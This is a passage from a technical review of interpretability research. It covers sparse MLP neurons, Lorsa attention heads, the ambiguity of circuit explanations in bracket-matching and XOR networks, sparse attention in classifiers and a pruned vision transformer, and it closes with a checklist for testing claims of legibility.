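MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

The matrix V_in determines which patterns activate each neuron, TopK keeps the eight largest activations, and V_out determines what each active neuron adds to the residual stream. The output is therefore the sum of at most eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

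The researchers trained the model on short children's stories and measured how well a language model could explain its neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most. It then had to use only this description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. The averages for 100 neurons per model were:

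| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The result for the equally wide dense model shows that extra neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. Sparse models may also need only modest extra width. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a model about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. These models are tiny and trained on simple text, so the relationship may not hold for models that need more abstract concepts.

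They also compressed one of the sparse MLPs into a dense one with an eighth as many neurons. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, expressions of time and verbs after "they". Dense neurons like this are often hard to label because each can take part in many unrelated computations.

A penalty on attention edges leaves the MLP untouched. If only a few MLP neurons were active in the sparse adder, a researcher could check each one to find out how the MLP turns 7 and 6 into 3. A neuron that responds only to 7 and 6 would suggest a lookup table, while one that responds to every pair with a sum of at least ten would suggest that the network detects a carry. Limiting active neurons makes them easier to label, but it could also change the network's method by encouraging memorisation, because a table that uses one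 neuron for each pair of digits is extremely sparse.

The known neurons are also useful for testing other interpretability tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder to imitate one of the sparse MLPs and compared its features with the real neurons. On average, the transcoder feature closest to a neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with it, where 1 means the same direction. This was far from perfect, even though the transcoder had the right number of features and the right number active at once. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features without imitating its computation, reached only 0.465.

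Faithfulness remains a concern for circuits made of sparse neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability the full model gave to "eat". Removing them from the full model reduced that probability to a fifth of its original value. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same level, and the median was 12. But the search fitted each circuit to a single prompt and set all other neurons to zero, and the model normalises its activations, so these circuits could have the same loopholes as the pronoun circuits. Searching for an equally small circuit that predicts "purple" instead of "eat" would give some idea of how easily the search can produce predictions the full model doesn't make.

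Korznikov and colleagues intervened on a neuron that seemed to represent hunger. Setting it to −5 times its normal activation made "eat" less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. This supports that interpretation, but the neuron's activation can never be negative in normal use, so setting it to zero, or to its value in a story without hunger, would be a more natural test.

### Splitting attention into smaller heads

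Attention can also be decomposed after training without changing the original model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each head writes in only one direction, and only a few are active for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 ordinary heads in each layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active per token. It aims to separate functions that share a head and reunite functions spread over several heads. About a quarter of the learned units had functions that were spread in this way. For "36+62=", three small heads identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to final digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only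 36 fits all three. These labels describe what the attention layer passes on, but each small head can still read from many tokens. Lorsa also only approximates the original layer, so its heads need testing against the real model. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version reports an early attempt to make every part of a toy transformer sparse, which revealed "clean global circuits".

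## Three cases in which sparsity or attention patterns did not reveal the computation

Pruning can produce small circuits that misrepresent a network, as some of the pronoun circuits did. Studies of bracket matching, text classification and image recognition found other ways a network can look simple while its computation stays unexplained. None of these studies penalised attention edges during training, so their results apply only partly to that method.

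### Matching brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, which form a Dyck language. The string "( [ ] )" is valid, but "( [ ) ]" is not, because its pairs cross. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. If the next bracket is a closing one, it must match the most recent bracket that is still open.

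After "( [ ] [ ]", the partner of the unclosed "(" is ")", and attention can find it in at least two ways. In a stack-like pattern, the last position reads only from "(". The pattern is named after the stack, a list where a program adds each opening bracket and removes it when its partner arrives.

The last position can also read equally from every bracket. Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and its depth of nesting. Let r₁ be the value vector of a round opening bracket at depth 1 and s₂ that of a square one at depth 2, and let every closing bracket have the negative of its partner's vector. The five vectors add up to

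r₁ + s₂ − s₂ + s₂ − s₂ = r₁

The matched pairs cancel, leaving the open bracket. If several brackets are open, the sum contains a vector for each, and the MLP can pick the deepest. The attention pattern is the same for every string of this length, so it doesn't show which brackets match.

Wen and colleagues prove that matched pairs must cancel in a two-layer transformer that predicts perfectly on strings of any length, if its first layer passes on only type and depth and every bracket contributes to the attention output. If a pair left even a small remainder, enough copies of that pair would outweigh the open bracket. Pairs can cancel whenever the attention score of an opening bracket exceeds its partner's by the same amount for every closing bracket that attends to them. With a difference of 1, for example, the opening bracket gets about 2.7 times the weight, and a partner vector 2.7 times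 as long offsets this. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including the uniform one. Models with attention fixed at uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training did not favour the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all reached at least 97% accuracy on similar strings. They compared the attention patterns from 40 random initialisations on one 16-bracket string by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

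### What an edge penalty would do with brackets

An edge penalty would probably push the second layer towards the stack-like pattern. On "( [ ] [ ]", uniform attention uses 15 edges, not counting those to the start-of-string marker. The stack-like method needs only two, one for each closing bracket. Opening brackets need none because each is itself the most recent open bracket. Closed gates can also block matched pairs completely, so no cancellation is needed.

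But this pattern wouldn't show the whole algorithm. To identify "(" as still open, the network has to compute the depth at each position, which depends on all the earlier brackets. Counting them directly takes up to ten edges in the first layer. The penalty could therefore leave a dense counting layer below a sparse retrieval layer, or it could damage the counting and make the network fail on long strings. The second layer would look equally sparse in both cases.

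A single attention pattern can also fit the wrong rule. On "( [ ] [ ]", a network that always reads from the first bracket has the same edge at the last position as one that tracks the stack. The two rules differ after "( [", where the first-bracket rule gives ")" but the right answer is "]". Longer strings are also a useful test, since Wen and colleagues found that their ordinary models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. They improved the results by adding a training term that penalised any change in the predictions when extra matched pairs preceded a string. This term encourages balanced attention patterns rather than sparse ones, so a preference for few edges may not be the most useful inductive bias for a task.

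A strong enough constraint can still lead networks to learn more similar attention patterns. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the average difference between attention patterns fell to 0.24 with one way of encoding type and depth. Training 40 models with an edge penalty and measuring the same difference would show whether the penalty has a similar effect.

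A one-layer model trained to copy its input attended only to closing brackets and still copied with over 90% accuracy. The residual stream already carries each token to its own output, so copying doesn't need attention to other positions, even though the pattern looks meaningful. The penalty should help more in this case, because it would discourage edges that don't improve the prediction.

Wen and colleagues also discuss two earlier experiments with apparently conflicting results. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) disabled attention heads and found that the most important ones were mostly hard to interpret. Voita and colleagues (2019) instead penalised the number of heads while the rest of the network retrained, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable roles, such as following syntax or attending to rare words. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the other heads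 could adapt only in the second experiment. If they are right, this supports sparse post-training, which lets the whole network adapt, but they add that the surviving heads may no longer correspond to the original ones.

### How many explanations fit one network

Even if the penalty led every network to the same edges, several explanations of what those edges do might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes researchers' tests. They counted how many explanations pass in networks small enough that they could test nearly every candidate.

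Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. They ran each possible subnetwork with everything else removed, and 85 gave all the right answers. This test is fairly weak, since Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough transformer with random weights can be pruned to approximate any given smaller one.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to label each neuron in a subnetwork as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the input 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. A cut-off at 0.5 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off at 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The 85 subnetworks had 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of 535.8 each. A few ambiguous neurons can give a subnetwork hundreds of sets, because the choices multiply. Six neurons with three possible labels each would give 729 combinations.

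They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons affected the output as the algorithm predicted. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", for example, or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

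As hidden layer size increased from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

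These results concern sparse explanations of ordinarily trained networks. An edge penalty changes the network itself, and closed gates should leave fewer subnetworks to consider. But the penalty doesn't determine how to label the information that moves along an open edge. In the sparse adder, the edge from the units place to the tens place could still convey a carry, a sum or two separate digits.

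There are also reasons to expect fewer explanations in larger models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. They warn that their toy MLPs differ greatly from language models, but they also say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

Another criterion can give a unique answer in a language model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined the two-name task in GPT-2 Small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in random seed. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient by the paper's criterion. GPT-2 Small had no sufficient pair and needed three heads. The circuits differed in size even though all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The paper also reports on 30 recurrent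 networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A circuit may therefore be unique within one network but differ in another, which is a good reason to train more than one sparse adder.

### Sparse attention in text classifiers

An attention edge leads to a vector that may contain information from many words. Suppose a classifier reads "The film was not good". An encoder turns each word into a hidden state, and an attention layer then combines these states into one vector for the decision. The encoder may already have added information about "not" to the hidden state at "good". If the attention layer selects only that state, its pattern highlights "good" and omits "not", even though "not" reverses the meaning.

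Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured this gap on film reviews labelled by sentiment (IMDb and SST) and on posts labelled by topic (20News). Their encoders were a two-layer transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network that here reads the text in both directions. They compared softmax with sparsemax, which can give weights of exactly zero, and with a variant with adjustable sparsity. They did not penalise the encoders for mixing information from different words.

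They measured a word's importance by how strongly a small change in its vector would affect the output, and also by deleting the word. They measured the spread of influence with entropy, scaled from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same amount). The influence of words on a single hidden state had an average entropy between 0.46 and 0.93. In a 200-word text, an entropy of 0.7 is equivalent to 41 equally influential words. Sparsemax lowered the average in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 0.10.

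They then used rank correlation to check whether attention weights rank the inputs in the same order as the gradient-based measure of importance. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| | Words: softmax | Words: sparsemax | Hidden states: softmax | Hidden states: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
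| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention usually identified the important hidden states better. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a state with zero weight can't contribute through the attention layer. For words, the correlation between attention and importance fell in all three transformers but in only one of the LSTMs. When the researchers measured importance by deleting words, the correlation rose in three comparisons and fell in three. The results clearly show that sparse attention doesn't close the gap between hidden states and words, but they are mixed on whether it widens the gap.

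Meister and colleagues also conclude that the influence of words on the final prediction becomes more dispersed as attention becomes sparser. However, the correlations they report between the sparsity setting and entropy, from −0.409 to −0.935, indicate the opposite, because they define a higher setting as sparser and a higher entropy as more dispersed. The safer finding is that entropy stayed high in all their models. They also acknowledge a contrary result from Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made their own measure more useful for explaining decisions.

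In another experiment relevant to post-training, they trained classifiers to attend as differently as possible from the original model. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76% when they kept the original model's other weights fixed, but stayed at 90% when they trained a new model from scratch to attend differently. A network can evidently move information to other hidden states and give equally good answers.

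Later work partly answers the objection. The attention-edge penalty applies to every attention layer, including the early ones that mix the words. At least one gate must open for "not" to reach the hidden state at "good" through a value vector, and a researcher can trace the open edges back to the input. The removal test by Lei and colleagues also changed the input itself, and the sparse model depended less on irrelevant objects in that test.

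Tracing a hidden state back to its words is harder in a language model. Sparse GPT-2 has about 660 open edges on 64 tokens, or roughly 0.86 per position in each of its 12 layers. If these edges were evenly spread, the number of paths into a position would grow by a factor of about 1.86 per layer, reaching about 1,700 (1.86¹²) after 12 layers. Many of these paths would start at the same words, and many would convey little. Still, a single open edge in the last layer may lead to a vector that combines much of the text. Barez and colleagues list one limitation of attention-sparse training, which is the need to fine-tune a trained model. The mixing of words in hidden states is another, at least for anyone who reads the attention patterns one layer at a time. Applying Meister and colleagues' entropy measure to sparse GPT-2 would show how much mixing remains.

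### A pruned vision transformer

Gao and colleagues obtained smaller circuits by training language models with sparse weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not simpler*, tested whether pruning an already trained vision transformer also produces smaller circuits. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. The main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

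The pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the typical strength of its input, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. A weight of 0.2 with an input strength of 10 scores 2, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 1. Zhang then fine-tuned the pruned model to recover accuracy. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, circuits in a model with 70% of its weights removed had about 2.5 times fewer edges (again, single weights) but about as many nodes as before. Neurons, learned features and explanations of individual predictions did not consistently become easier to interpret.

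The latest version adds a control, a dense model given the same fine-tuning but no pruning. Fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%, so comparing the pruned model with the original would mix the effects of pruning and further training. Zhang also compared circuits that match their full model's behaviour equally well.

| | Original | Fine-tuned only | 70% pruned and fine-tuned | 90% pruned and fine-tuned |
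|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well neurons distinguish classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Share of nodes in a class's circuit | 15.0% | 0.24 points more | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of surviving weights in the circuit | 22.8% | – | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Advantage of explanation maps over random maps | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The neuron scores show why the control matters. After pruning to 70%, neurons seem worse at distinguishing classes than those in the original model, but they are slightly better than those in the fine-tuned dense model. Pruning had the opposite effect in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, so neither result supports a general claim about sparsity.

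The circuits contained far fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. At 70% sparsity, the circuit used 24.2% of the surviving weights, or 7.3% of the original total, which is about 3.1 times fewer than in the dense circuit. Removing 70% of the dense circuit's weights uniformly would have left 3.3 times fewer. At 90% sparsity, the circuit had about 9.2 times fewer weights, compared with 10 times fewer under uniform removal. The number of nodes is more informative because pruning weights doesn't automatically reduce it. In each pruned model, only 30 to 35 of the 100 classes tested had a smaller circuit than in the original.

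The explanation maps mark the parts of a picture that supposedly matter for a prediction. To test a map, Zhang deleted pixels in order of their claimed importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. It fell faster in pruned models, which under this test indicates a better map. But it also fell faster when a random map set the order, because pruning had made the models fragile. Replacing a random 10% of nodes with their average activations left the original model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models with about half, and the 90%-pruned ones with 1–2%.

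A sparse attention model could mislead researchers in the same way. If the penalty removes backup routes, cutting an edge will do more damage, so the edge will look more important even if researchers have misunderstood what it does. Cutting the same number of other open edges would show how much of the damage comes from general fragility.

Zhang also found evidence that circuits can be meaningful in a dense model. After Zhang pruned the model without fine-tuning it, restoring the weights inside a class's circuit undid 93% of the loss in log-probability for that class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on the American alligator class fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored its circuit. The circuits came from the dense model before pruning, so they couldn't have done well on this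 test simply by fitting the pruned model.

The comparison still depends on how one extracts the circuits. Without a clamp on layer normalisation, pruned circuits can look smaller than dense ones because of the same loophole that affected the pronoun circuits. The order of the training images also changed the result. On 20 classes, the circuits of one 90%-pruned model were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense ones when the images were shown in order of class, and 1.46 points larger when the order was random.

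Zhang's results have limited bearing on an attention-edge penalty, because Zhang pruned weights and left attention free to read from every patch. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Sparse post-training falls between the two, because it starts from a trained dense model but keeps training it under the penalty. It also left circuits with fewer heads, but Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison has no control like Zhang's fine-tuned dense model.

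### Checks for a claim that sparsity made a model legible

1. Intervene on the proposed mechanism and on a control of the same size. For an attention edge, this means opening or closing its gate and doing the same to other edges. To test whether a word matters, change the word itself, since a hidden state can contain information from many words.

2. Predict the model's answers on new inputs that separate the proposed method from its rivals. The string "( [" distinguishes stack tracking from reading the first bracket, and 47 + 56 tests whether an adder passes on a carry. A prediction of a specific wrong answer is especially useful.

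3. Compare the sparse model with a dense one that has had the same further training, at the same loss. Use the same circuit search and the same standard of faithfulness for both, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

4. Measure something that the penalty doesn't reduce automatically. For attention edges, this could be the number of heads or MLP features in a circuit, or how much better people predict the model's behaviour once they have the explanation. Report circuit edges as a share of the open edges too.
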